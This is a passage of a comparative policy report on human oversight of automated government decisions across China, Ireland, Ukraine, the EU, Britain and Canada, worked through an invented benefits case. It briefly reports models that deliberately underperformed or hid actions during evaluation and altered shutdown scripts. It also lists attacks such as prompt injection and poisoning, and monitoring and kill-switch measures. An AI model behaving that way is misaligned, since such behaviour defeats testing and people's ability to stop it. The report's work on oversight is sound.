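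Financial regulators expressed similar doubts in 2026. In May, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, considered overall accountability more important than human review of each output. In June, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, called it "unlikely to be realistic" to rely on a human in the loop for everything an AI agent does, as Seers (2026) reported for Reuters. In her speech, *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), she pointed to how quickly AI's abilities were growing.

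The Bank of England also hosts a consortium of people from finance, technology and universities. In its *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February, one member warned that errors could become hard to detect as firms adopt more AI, and said firms might need to monitor a system's components in real time, not only its outputs. Other members worried that an emergency switch could stop payments across the financial system. These are the members' opinions, not the Bank's policy. The *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for June still list a human in the loop among the controls for generative AI, along with adversarial testing and records of decisions.

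The regulators' doubts are mainly about speed and scale. An agent that trades or makes payments may act thousands of times before anyone can read a file. But the invented agency could review all 10,000 monthly cases with about 11 officials, and a suspension can wait two days. Breeden's argument therefore applies much better to automated trading than to rent support.

Institutional accountability can fail as well. Ministers, senior officials and tribunals had authority over Robodebt, but it still ran for more than four years. An agency's leaders may have political or financial reasons to keep a bad system, while an official who checks a claimant's payslip can see evidence of an error. If the agency abolished her review, its leaders would lose reports that might make them reconsider.

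Defenders of individual review often appeal to dignity and individual justice rather than accuracy. Green acknowledges their argument that a public body should consider each person's circumstances instead of treating her only as a member of a statistical group. Even if a model correctly predicts that people with the woman's record usually no longer qualify, she can reasonably want somebody to consider why she might be an exception. This argument supports a real hearing, but not a 20-second approval of the model's score, because the official hasn't considered her circumstances.

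When Parliament gives an official a discretionary power, British administrative law requires her to exercise it herself. She may not hand it to an outsider without permission or commit herself in advance to following a policy blindly. Zerilli and colleagues think that uncritical reliance on an algorithm probably breaks these rules. On this view, current law requires a person to consider the case even if the machine would be right more often. Legislators can change the law, so this argument from legality doesn't establish what the law ought to require.

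The argument from responsibility is that somebody must answer for a decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* sets two conditions: the system must respond to human reasons, and its behaviour must be traceable to a person who understood it and could influence it. The official who signs a benefit suspension often fails the second condition, because she didn't choose the model and can't change the threshold. The head of benefits might meet it without reading any case files. The argument therefore supports naming an accountable person more clearly than it supports having an official approve every case.

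*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* objects that the debate concentrates too much on the person operating the system, and asks whether the person subject to the decision can understand, question and influence it. The invented agency could therefore ask its reviewer to telephone the claimant before approving the suspension, as well as compare the score with the file. The claimant might then explain that the payroll record belongs to another woman with the same name, which neither the model nor the reviewer could have learned from the file.

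## What do security agencies in China, Ukraine and Western countries advise?

Security agencies also recommend human oversight, mostly in guidance that is not legally binding, but they rarely specify which decisions need a person. The guidance from China, Ireland, Ukraine and five English-speaking countries is similar on monitoring but differs more on how much an AI system may do alone.

### Who issued the guidance and whether it binds

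The Chinese document closest to the invented agency's work is *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models*. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, published it in October 2025 with the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning ministry. It covers the use of large models, such as language models, in government departments at every level. CAC and NDRC call it a "basic reference", but much of it sets out what departments "shall" do, and it repeats duties from binding rules, such as filing algorithms with the regulator.

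The guidelines also allow provinces to provide models to the offices below them, while county governments should in principle use the higher-level government's model instead of building their own. CAC and NDRC want to avoid waste and the security risks of many separate systems. A shared model is easier to monitor well, but its mistakes affect every agency that uses it. If 20 agencies the size of the invented agency shared a model with a 2% error rate, they would get 4,000 wrong results a month, and the errors would affect the same kinds of claimant in every county.

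In September 2026 China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued a broader document, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). CAC guided the work, according to a notice on the Xinhua news agency's website (新华网), *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2025), discussing the previous version, described TC260 as China's most influential AI standards body. The framework is not mandatory, but regulators may use it as a benchmark, according to the law scholar Wen Yuheng in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026).

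Another Chinese document deals only with AI agents. CAC, NDRC and the industry ministry released it on 8 May 2026 as a set of "implementation opinions". Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* describes it as the first Chinese policy to treat agents as a separate subject. According to City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations*, agents in high-risk sectors such as health care and public safety will face mandatory standards, government filing and product recalls, while low-risk sectors will regulate themselves.

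The Western documents are advisory. The NSA encourages organisations to adopt the measures in its joint guidance on AI agents, issued with agencies in four other countries. NCSC-IE calls its guidelines for Irish public bodies advisory and warns that they do not establish compliance with any law. Ukraine's State Service of Special Communications and Information Protection likewise says that its *Рекомендації з кіберзахисту інформаційно-комунікаційних систем* (cyber-protection recommendations for systems that use AI) are voluntary and create no legal rules, unlike Russia's Order 117.

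A public body can still make such non-binding advice binding on a supplier through a contract. NCSC-IE asks public bodies to define their security requirements in the procurement specification, before they choose a supplier. If the invented agency's contract required that named staff be able to suspend the system, the supplier would have to make that possible.

### What AI may do alone

CAC and NDRC tell departments to keep large models in a "supportive" role and to define the boundaries of their use. Most of the 13 uses they suggest help a person with tasks such as drafting a document, reviewing an application or deciding how to handle a case. In one, however, a model classifies and ranks incoming documents and calls and helps send them to the right staff. If the invented agency used such a model and it put the woman's letter about the wrong payroll record at the bottom of the queue, her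 payments could stop before an official read the letter, even though the model had decided nothing about her claim.

The guidelines also encourage departments to explore AI agents, which are harder to keep in a supportive role because they take actions. According to AlgeriaTech, the May 2026 opinions address this by dividing decisions into three tiers: those only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation, and those an agent may make on its own. City News Service adds that users keep the final decision and can see what the agent does.

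These tiers limit automation more clearly than the word "supportive" does, but they protect the control of the user, who in a benefits office is the official rather than the claimant. Under these tiers, an official who authorises an agent to suspend 300 people's benefits has kept the final decision, even if she hasn't opened any of their files.

TC260's framework lists excessive permissions among the main risks of agents, because an agent with too many permissions may use tools or carry out sensitive operations that its owner never meant to allow. It recommends grading risks by where an organisation uses AI, how sophisticated the system is and the scale at which it operates, then matching safeguards to the grade. Robodebt, a crude formula applied to hundreds of thousands of people, would have scored low for sophistication and high for scale. Averaging the three scores might make such a system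 look only moderately risky, so it would be safer to let the highest score determine the grade.

Besides limits on agents' privileges, the joint guidance recommends that organisations introduce agents in stages.

Each stage has to be long enough to reveal rare faults. Suppose an agent wrongly closes one claim in 1,000. At full volume, it would wrongly close about ten claims a month, but a trial of 1,000 cases has a 37% chance of including no wrong closures. Extending the trial to 3,000 cases cuts that chance to 5%.

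NCSC-IE asks whether a system's design enforces the required level of oversight, with a human in the loop "where the risk profile demands it". Separate guidelines from Ireland's public expenditure department set that level. In NCSC-IE's example of an assistant that answers public enquiries but may not determine eligibility, the designers also keep live case files out of the documents it can search. Without a claimant's file, the assistant would be poorly placed to decide the claim, even if someone later gave it permission by mistake. It also couldn't help a caseworker notice that a payroll record belongs to another person.

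In a second Irish example, the limit depends on staff. A department of about 500 people adopts a browser-based assistant that has access only to what they type or upload. The department forbids them to submit case files or personal data, but an official could still describe a claimant without naming her, ask whether to suspend her payments and follow the answer. The department tries to prevent this through compulsory training on over-reliance and by requiring staff to check the assistant's output against authoritative sources.

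The Ukrainian recommendations set no limit on what a model may decide. The State Service wants organisations to establish, before they introduce AI, which tasks it will perform, how this will differ from doing them without AI, and whether they need AI for them. The answers should be precise and measurable. An agency could follow this advice by answering that its model will suspend 300 people a month without an official's involvement, saving 50 hours of work.

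To stop prompt injection, Ukraine's State Service recommends that systems automatically block or reject suspicious requests, which adds an automatic decision. If such a filter wrongly rejected 0.5% of 10,000 genuine letters a month, 50 claimants would get no answer. The invented agency should send rejected letters to an official, who can read a hidden instruction without obeying it.

### What to monitor

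CAC and NDRC ask departments to test models before launch, audit their logs regularly, and monitor their accuracy, security and response times in real time. They do not set an error rate at which a department must stop using a model. For services to the public, they require strict review of the model's output and list measures that include manual review, automatic risk control and comparing the answers of several models. Departments choose among these according to the situation and their technical abilities, so one might argue that a department needs no human reviewer if two models agree.

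However, two models that receive the same bad data can make the same mistake. For example, two models might each get 2% of 10,000 yes-or-no cases wrong, with half of each model's errors coming from the same faulty payroll records. They would agree on at least 100 wrong results, compared with about four if their errors were independent.

NCSC-IE gives more detail on how to respond to problems. It says public bodies should set alert thresholds for drift, unusual queries and unexpected outputs, and give trained staff the access and authority to override the system. In the public-enquiry example, the department tests separate kill switches for the public and caseworker versions, so it can shut down one and keep the other running. Each body has to choose its own thresholds, which may be hard for a small office without specialists. NCSC-IE has announced a workbook in which project teams can record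 evidence for each control.

The Irish guidelines also recommend monitoring the people who use AI. NCSC-IE asks public bodies to look for unauthorised AI tools and for use of approved systems outside their agreed purpose. For example, if caseworkers found their approved assistant slow and pasted files into a public chatbot instead, the approved model's statistics would not show that another model was influencing decisions. Caseworkers would be using the approved assistant outside its agreed purpose if they asked it whether a particular claimant qualifies.

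The Ukrainian document has the most detailed list of attacks. It covers seven types:

- compromise of the supply chain
- poisoning of training data
- poisoning of the model itself
- adversarial inputs
- prompt injection
- model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data from a model's outputs
- model theft, in which an attacker trains a copy on the original's answers

The countermeasures for all seven include some form of monitoring. According to the State Service, adversarial inputs make a model misclassify with high confidence, so a confidence threshold would put them in the automatic group.

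The recommendations can also help with unintentional errors. For example, the State Service suggests measuring the average time between an event and its appearance in the system. At the invented agency, this could reveal late payroll records, but an average can also hide them. If 95% of records arrive after one day and 5% after 90 days, the average delay is only about 5.5 days, even though 500 of the 10,000 claimants have a record three months out of date. The agency should therefore track the longest delays as well.

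Monitoring is harder if a model behaves differently when it is being tested. TC260's framework describes reports of models that deliberately performed worse or hid their actions after recognising that they were being evaluated, and of others that altered a shutdown script to keep working. It says such behaviour challenges both safety testing and people's ability to interrupt a system.

Chinese officials acknowledge gaps in testing too. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on China National Radio's website, Wang Zhiwei of CAC's data and technology centre said China still needed regular professional tests for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of guardrails. Another official, Li Yangchun, described a system that combines companies' own assessments with outside verification and spot checks by regulators. The spot checks matter most if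 a supplier knows the standard tests in advance and can tune its model to pass them.

An auditor may also struggle to establish what caused an outcome when agents are involved. The NSA's list of risk sources includes the connections between agents and other systems, and the opacity of agents, which makes accountability hard to trace. If one agent at the invented agency read the payroll record, a second calculated the woman's income and a third stopped her payments, each agent's log might show a correct step. The agency would need the same case number in all three logs to find where the wrong record entered.

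### Decisions closed to automation

The Chinese guidelines for government models do not expressly forbid replacing an official's judgment with a model's. The "supportive" role they give models suggests such a limit, but CAC and NDRC don't define the role or say what an official must do before adopting a model's recommendation. A department could call its model supportive even if officials approved every proposal within seconds.

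Their strictest rule bars departments from putting state secrets and other sensitive information into unclassified models. A department therefore could not use such a model even to summarize a visa file that contains intelligence reports. The rent case contains no such secrets, so the rule would not protect the claimant, even though she could lose her home.

Xinhua's website (新华网) produced a Chinese industry guide for assistant agents, released in June 2026, with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, and others. The guide requires human review of high-risk operations and of financial operations that move money, according to 新华网's *《智能助手类智能体安全分级规范与建设指南》发布* (2026). In health care, an agent's suggestions may not replace a licensed doctor. For government use, the guide requires a mechanism for human review, but 新华网's article mentions no rule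 that an agent may not replace an official.

The guide's five levels rank how well an agent resists attacks, so level 5 means the strongest protection. Buyers could confuse them with the levels in the autonomy matrix from Ukraine's digital ministry, where the highest level means the least human involvement. A public body that orders a "level 5 agent" without naming the scale might get a very secure product or one that acts with little human involvement.

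NCSC-IE comes closest to reserving decisions like the woman's for humans. In its example, the assistant may not determine eligibility "or anything else affecting a person's rights", and caseworkers still make those decisions. But NCSC-IE presents this as an illustration, not a template, so another Irish department could follow the guidelines and set different limits.

The table compares the documents on these points. For the framework, it covers the principles and the list of risks, and for the joint guidance, it covers the NSA's summary.

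| Document | Does it bind? | Cap on what AI may do alone | Monitoring | Decisions closed to automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese guidelines for government models (CAC and NDRC) | Official guidance, with some duties from binding rules | "Supportive" role, undefined | Real-time, including accuracy | None expressly |
| Framework 3.0 (TC260) | No, but a possible benchmark | Warns against excessive permissions | Technical monitoring and risk warnings | Not mentioned |
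| Chinese opinions on agents, in press accounts | Mandatory standards to follow in high-risk sectors | Three tiers of decisions | Users can see agents' actions | Those in the user-only tier |
| Joint guidance on agents (NSA and partners) | No | Warns against excessive privileges and recommends gradual deployment | Rigorous monitoring | Not mentioned |
| Irish guidelines (NCSC-IE) | No | Human in the loop where the risk requires it | Drift, outputs and staff use, with alert thresholds | None in general, eligibility in one example |
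| Ukrainian recommendations (State Service) | No | None on decisions | Data, inputs, outputs and suppliers | None |

### Why the documents differ

Part of the difference comes from the kind of AI each agency had in mind. The Ukrainian recommendations deal mainly with models that classify inputs or answer questions, where an attacker wants a wrong output or the data behind it. The obvious defences are cleaner data, filters and monitoring. The joint guidance deals with agents, which can also send money or delete files, so it had to cover their permissions.

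Because of this division, the advice might not cover the invented agency's scoring model. The model is not an agent, but it can stop a claimant's rent support if the agency connects it directly to the payment system. An agency should therefore apply the advice on privileges to the whole system, including the ordinary software that acts on a model's output.

Legal force only partly explains how precise the guidance is. NCSC-IE can phrase its guidelines as questions because each public body answers them for itself, whereas an inspector who enforces an order needs terms she can test. But CAC and NDRC tell departments what they "shall" do without defining "supportive", and the advisory Irish guidelines are more exact about who must be able to suspend a system than the Chinese ones are about who must make a decision.

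Governments also differ in how they divide this guidance among agencies. Irish public bodies have to read the security guidelines together with the public expenditure department's guidelines, data-protection law and the EU's AI Act. Ukraine's security recommendations set no limit on automatic decisions, but its digital ministry separately advises human approval for irreversible actions. The absence of limits in one security document is therefore weak evidence that a country has none. Still, a security officer who reads only her own agency's guidance may never see the rule about human approval.

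The authorities also differ in what they want to control. CAC and NDRC ask departments to detect illegal, harmful and sensitive content, to draw on news media's experience in reviewing training data, and to protect the government's credibility. Under their guidelines, human reviewers mainly check a model's text. A reviewer could confirm that a suspension letter contains no forbidden content and cites the right law, but still miss that the payroll record belongs to someone else.

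Ireland and Ukraine, like China, have reasons to keep control of the technology. In the Irish example, the department hosts its own model on a private cloud to keep control of citizens' queries. The Ukrainian State Service warns that foreign products may be biased because nobody has adapted them to Ukrainian conditions, and TC260 warns that other countries could cut off China's supply of chips and software. These concerns don't determine whether an official should read the woman's file.

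"Human control" can also mean either keeping an AI system under the state's control or giving a claimant a hearing, and a tested kill switch helps only with the first. TC260's principles call for AI to remain under human control at all times and name agents' loss of control as a prominent risk. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the dangers that researchers at Anthropic have warned about.

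Protecting a model can conflict with explaining its decisions. The Ukrainian State Service recommends preventing model inversion by restricting outputs to authorised users and revealing as few probabilities and internal details as possible. An agency might use this advice to refuse to tell the woman why it suspended her payments. But it could withhold the score of 0.91 and still show her the payroll record, which would be more useful to her because she could see at once that the name was hers but the employer was not.

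## Where does European law forbid a decision without a person?

Security guidance mostly lets each agency decide whether an official must read the woman's file, but EU data-protection law forbids an agency from stopping her rent support by software alone unless a statute allows it. Germany and France add their own conditions, and from December 2027 the EU's AI Act will require human oversight of systems like the agency's. Britain inherited the EU's data-protection rule but replaced it with a looser one in February 2026.

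### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Its Article 22, *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions that involve no human being. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023) was the court's first judgment on the article, as Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes. It sets out three conditions, all of which must hold:

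1. There is a decision about a person.
2. The decision rests solely on automated processing.
3. The decision has a legal effect on her or affects her in a similarly serious way.

If the model suspends the woman's payments by itself, the suspension meets all three conditions. The court also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so an agency can break it even if no claimant objects or asks for an official. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* connects the rule with human dignity, because it protects people from becoming the mere object of a machine's decision. That can happen even if the model is right 99.9% of the time, so accuracy is not a defence.

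*Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, lists the exceptions: the person's explicit consent, a contract that makes the decision necessary, and an EU or member state law that authorises it. Only a law is much use to the invented agency, because the woman has no contract with it and can't freely refuse consent to the body that helps pay her rent. The law must also provide safeguards that at least let her reach a human being, give her view and contest the decision. If the agency used health data, it would also need her explicit consent or a substantial public interest recognised in law.

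The SCHUFA case began when a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA what data it held about her, it told her the score and outlined its method but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that it made no decisions itself, because its customers chose whether to lend.

The German court that referred the case saw a gap in this argument. If only the lender makes a decision, SCHUFA doesn't have to explain the score, and the lender can't explain it because it doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated it. The European judges avoided the gap by counting the score itself as a decision, because lenders almost always refused a loan when the score was poor.

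Under this reasoning, the invented agency's decision could count as made when the model produces 0.91. The agency would then need a statute even though an official signs every suspension. The ruling concerned two separate companies, so it is less certain how it applies to one agency that both calculates and uses the score and can explain both steps. But DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports that Hamburg's data-protection commissioner compared AI systems with credit agencies on the day of the judgment, because AI systems also often prepare decisions.

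Courts will find it hard to tell how strongly officials draw on an accurate model. If the model is right in 98% of cases, even a perfect reviewer would agree with it that often, which looks much like the lenders' behaviour in SCHUFA. A court would have to examine what the official does with each file, as the Austrian courts tried to do with employment advisers.

The authorising statute also has to cover creating a score, not only using it. Germany had a law on how businesses may use credit scores, but the referring court doubted that it authorised anyone to create them. A benefits statute that only lets officials consult a risk score could have the same defect.

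### Discretion in German law

German law also limits when an authority may fully automate an administrative act, which is a binding decision in an individual case, such as a permit or a suspension. Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, allows full automation only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of judgement.

An official has discretion if the law lets her choose between outcomes even when the facts are clear. If a statute says the agency *must* stop payments to anyone who earns more than €2,000 a month, she has no choice once she has established the income. If the statute says the agency *may* stop them, she can consider that the claimant's extra work ends next month. An authority has a margin of judgement where the courts leave an assessment largely to it, as they do with the marking of state examinations.

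The hypothetical agency *may* suspend the woman's payments, so section 35a forbids it to automate that decision. To allow automation, parliament would have to remove the official's choice or write a special exception. This is a weakness of the test, because a legislature can permit automation by making the rule more rigid. Rigid repayment rules caused much of the harm in the Dutch childcare scandal.

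A rule that leaves no choice still depends on facts, and a score of 0.91 is only an estimate that the woman earns too much. German authorities must investigate the facts of a case. If they use automatic systems, they must also consider relevant information the person provides that the system would not have found, such as a letter explaining that the payroll record belongs to somebody else.

In reality, German housing benefit comes under a separate provision in the Social Code, which allows full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case. The provision does not mention discretion. Under it, the agency could probably suspend the woman's payments automatically until she disputed the payroll record, provided it also met the GDPR's conditions.

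The German tax code has a similar provision and a simple way to find such cases. Tax returns include a free-text field, and a taxpayer who uses it to raise something unusual gives the office a reason to have an official look at her return. The invented agency could announce each suspension by letter a week ahead and include a similar field, though this would not help a claimant who never opened the letter. If 50 of 1,000 claimants filled in the field, officials would have a little over eight hours of extra work a month.

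### French limits on algorithms that change their own rules

France allows some administrative decisions that rest solely on an algorithm, even where an official would have had discretion. The Constitutional Council, which checks statutes against the constitution, upheld this in decision 2018-765 DC of 12 June 2018 because the law contained several safeguards. An agency must state in its decision that it used an algorithm and explain the algorithm's main features on request. It may not rely solely on the algorithm if explaining how the algorithm works would reveal a protected secret, or if the algorithm uses sensitive data. If someone appeals to the agency, the agency must decide again without relying solely on the algorithm.

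The Council added that the agency must control the algorithm and any changes to it well enough to explain to the person in detail how it processed their case. It concluded that an agency may not base an individual administrative decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and validation.

The Council was concerned with the claimant's right to an explanation, but a security officer would want much the same rule. A model that keeps learning may treat the claimant differently from how it treated her neighbour the day before. If the agency hasn't kept the earlier version, it can't explain the difference to either of them. Hash checks also don't work on such a model, and a fraudster can change its rules by submitting misleading claims for it to learn from. Freezing the model between tested versions deals with both the explanation and the security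 problems.

Fixing a model's parameters stops it from revising its own rules, but doesn't make it right or easy to explain. The agency may still be unable to say in detail why a neural network produced an output of 0.91. Even a fixed rule that anyone can explain may be unlawful, as the one in Australia's Robodebt scheme was.

Some newer systems are harder to classify. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed during use, but an AI agent that saves notes on old cases and reads them before deciding new ones can start to decide differently without any change to those parameters. If a supplier replaces a hosted model, its engineers, not the algorithm, have changed the rules. But the agency has not validated the new model and would struggle to show that it controls the system.

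The invented agency could therefore suspend the woman's payments automatically in France if its model were fixed, used no health data and produced results that staff could explain to her. If the model retrained itself every night, somebody would have to validate each new version, and thirty validations a month could easily become a formality.

The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar conclusion about air passengers' data in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022). EU law requires authorities to set in advance the criteria they use to screen passengers for links to terrorism and serious crime. The court held that this requirement excludes self-learning systems that can change the criteria without human review.

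### Human oversight in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates how organisations build and run AI systems, and its strictest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The invented agency's model is therefore high-risk. The Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work, but not those that profile people, as this model does.

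Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The design must also help them remain aware of automation bias. A separate article requires the agency to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

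Article 14 does not require a person to approve each suspension. The oversight it requires depends on the risk, the context and the system's autonomy, so a supervisor who watches the totals and can halt the batch might be enough. The agency could then comply with Article 14 and still break Article 22 of the GDPR, because nobody had considered the woman's case. Article 14 also sets no minimum share of errors that the supervisor must catch. Given the evidence on reviewers, making the supervisor aware of automation bias is unlikely to be enough.

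The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces in a crowd with a list of wanted people. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. If each person would accept 30% of false matches, and their mistakes are independent, both would accept only 9%. If the second person sees that the first has agreed, their mistakes are no longer independent and the second check catches fewer false matches.

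EU or national lawmakers may exempt police, migration, border and asylum authorities from the two-person check where they consider it disproportionate. These are among the authorities most likely to use such systems. The check would not apply to the rent case. It also would not apply if the agency confirmed the woman's identity by comparing her face with her own passport photograph, because the system would not be searching for her among other people.

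The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private company runs them. The GDPR doesn't cover national security either. A model that an intelligence service uses only to select people for surveillance would therefore fall outside both laws, but a benefits office that used the same model to look for fraud could not rely on the exemption.

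The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force six days earlier and postponed them. According to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as the invented agency's, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products. During the 16-month delay for stand-alone systems, the agency would handle 160,000 cases and get 3,200 wrong.

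The National Law Review warns organisations not to treat the amendment as a broad pause. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows that the Act's general application date remained 2 August 2026. The postponement also leaves Article 22 of the GDPR unchanged. The European Commission has drafted guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

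### Britain's right of challenge

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with four new articles. An organisation that uses ordinary personal data no longer needs consent, a contract or a statute to let software make a significant decision. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* quotes the regulator describing the new system as "a right of challenge with safeguards". As Erskine-Fox points out, the change does not apply to decisions made before 5 February 2026.

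The government considered the old rules too complex, according to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*. It wanted to remove unnecessary hurdles and encourage innovation and efficiency while keeping protection against unfairness and discrimination. This is a reasonable argument for automatic grants, which seldom harm the people who receive them. It is weaker for suspensions, where the agency saves time but a mistake harms the claimant.

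The amended *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* keeps the stricter conditions for sensitive data. Organisations also may not justify automatic decisions by a "recognised legitimate interest", one of a set of purposes approved in advance, such as fraud prevention. Anyone who assesses whether a person was meaningfully involved must consider how far the decision depends on profiling. Ministers may add safeguards by regulation if Parliament approves, but they may not use this power to amend the article that contains the basic safeguards.

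The ICO's draft guidance *How do we carry out ADM lawfully?* (2026) sets a higher barrier for public bodies. Under the guidance, a public authority generally can't rely on people's consent, because it has power over them. It can instead rely on its public task, but only if automation is necessary for that task and no less intrusive method would reasonably work. Greater speed and consistency are not enough by themselves.

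The invented agency would find it hard to show that automatic suspensions are necessary. If the model proposes 1,000 suspensions a month, officials could review them in about 167 hours, little more than one full-time job. British law no longer prohibits an automatic suspension based on payroll data, but the agency might still have no lawful basis for one. This conclusion rests on the regulator's reading of "necessary", and a court could read the word more generously.

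If the agency had a lawful basis, it would have to explain the individual decision to the woman. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) recommends telling people which factors contributed and whether another organisation's data influenced the result, which would lead her to the payroll record. She could then send in her own evidence and have a person review the decision. The ICO calls this review "human intervention" to distinguish it from "human involvement", which comes before a decision and takes it outside these rules. The reviewer needs the original data, her new evidence and the authority to change the result.

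The agency must act on her request within a month, or within three if the case is complex. The safeguards do not require it to keep paying her in the meantime, so she could miss up to three monthly rent payments before an official corrected the record.

The protection also depends on how many people ask for a review. Suppose the model wrongly suspends payments to 100 claimants a month, 40 of them ask for a review, and reviewers correct 90% of those cases. That leaves 64 people without money they are owed. If officials instead had to approve each suspension beforehand and caught 60% of the mistakes, 40 people would wrongly lose their payments. A right of challenge would match that result only if two thirds of the people wrongly suspended used it, and they would still go without their payments while they waited.

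The draft advises organisations to monitor the results of these reviews, since frequent reversals may point to a fault in the system. At the hypothetical agency, 36 successful challenges out of 40 should prompt an investigation. But the agency would learn nothing about the 60 people who did not complain unless it looked for similar cases itself.

Critics object to the scope of the rules and their enforcement. EPIC, an American privacy organisation, told the regulator that its guidance addresses "an extremely narrow area" of automated decision-making. If an official reads the woman's file properly and still makes a mistake, these safeguards do not apply, even though a model proposed the suspension, and she would have to rely on her ordinary rights of appeal. In June 2026, Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reported accusations that the regulator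 was ignoring thousands of complaints. A responsive regulator matters more under a right of challenge than under a ban, because claimants need somewhere to go when an agency rejects or ignores a challenge.

Simple formulas are also hard to classify. The ICO says automated decisions need not involve AI, but it excludes systems that only apply a preset rule. Estimating someone's fortnightly earnings by averaging her annual income, as in Robodebt, is better seen as an evaluation of her personal data, so the safeguards should apply. A government running such a scheme might argue that averaging is only a preset rule. The safeguards would probably not cover a system that only checks a correct payslip against an income limit.

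The guidance may still change. The consultation has closed, and ICO's *Technology*, a list of planned publications, schedules the final version for winter 2026. Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that regulations in effect since 12 May 2026 also require the regulator to write a code of practice on AI and automated decisions. On 30 September a new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's functions with the same powers, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). In mid-November, ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, still described both the guidance and the code as forthcoming.

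### One suspension under five rules

The result depends on both the country and what the official does. The table applies when the agency has discretion and uses only payroll data.

| Rule | The model suspends alone | An official approves within seconds | An official reviews the file properly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Forbidden unless a law authorises it | Probably the same, after SCHUFA | Outside the ban |
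| German section 35a | Forbidden | Not fully automatic, but unlawful if she did not use her discretion | Allowed |
| French rule on algorithms | Allowed if the model is fixed and staff can explain the result | Arguably the same conditions | The limit on self-revising algorithms does not apply |
| AI Act, from December 2027 | Allowed with effective oversight | Allowed, but weak evidence of effective oversight | Allowed, if the system meets the other high-risk duties |
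| British law | Allowed with safeguards, if automation is necessary | Counts as fully automatic | Allowed without the special safeguards |

An agency gains little by having an official quickly approve suspensions. It pays the official but, under the GDPR and British law, probably still has all the duties that come with a fully automated decision.

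## How do Canada, the United States and Australia limit automation through agency rules?

Britain and the EU limit automation by statute, while Canada, the United States and Australia rely more on instructions from central government to its agencies. Governments can issue these instructions faster than a legislature can pass a law, but they can also rewrite them, allow exceptions or fail to check whether agencies comply.

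Canada has the most exact instructions of the three countries. In 2019, it became one of the first countries to adopt binding rules on automated government decisions, but a general AI law has been harder to pass. Arnold, Piovesan and colleagues report in *Canada Trends and Developments* (2026) that the country's most ambitious AI bill lapsed when parliament dissolved before the 2025 election.

### What the Canadian directive covers

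The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to federal systems that make administrative decisions about clients or help officials make them. The government last amended it on 24 June 2025. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the changes strengthened transparency, testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials. Agencies had until 24 June 2026 to make older systems comply, as The Button Newsletter's *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector* notes.

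The directive applies even when an official takes part in the decision. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* says the directive covers a system that only gives an official a score, a summary or matched data. At the invented agency, it would therefore cover both the database that attached the payroll record to the woman's file and the model that produced 0.91. It also covers pilots if their results affect real people.

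The directive also covers technology other than AI. It would clearly apply to MiDAS, which used chains of programmed questions, if a federal department used that system. Robodebt is a harder case because the guide excludes systems that only automate calculations or apply clear criteria from legislation. The directive would cover Robodebt only if treating averaged income as proof of a debt counts as replacing an official's judgement, which it arguably does.

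About 97 federal institutions must comply with the directive. The Canada Revenue Agency is exempt under the law that created it, so a scandal like the Dutch childcare one, which began at a tax authority, could happen in Canada outside these rules. The armed forces are also exempt, but the defence department is not.

### From a questionnaire to a level

Before using a system, an agency must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* contains 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 77. The calculation has three steps:

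1. The agency adds up its risk points to get a raw score.
2. If it earns at least 80% of the safeguard points, which means 62 of the 77, it deducts 15% from the raw score.
3. It divides the result by 169, and the percentage determines the level.

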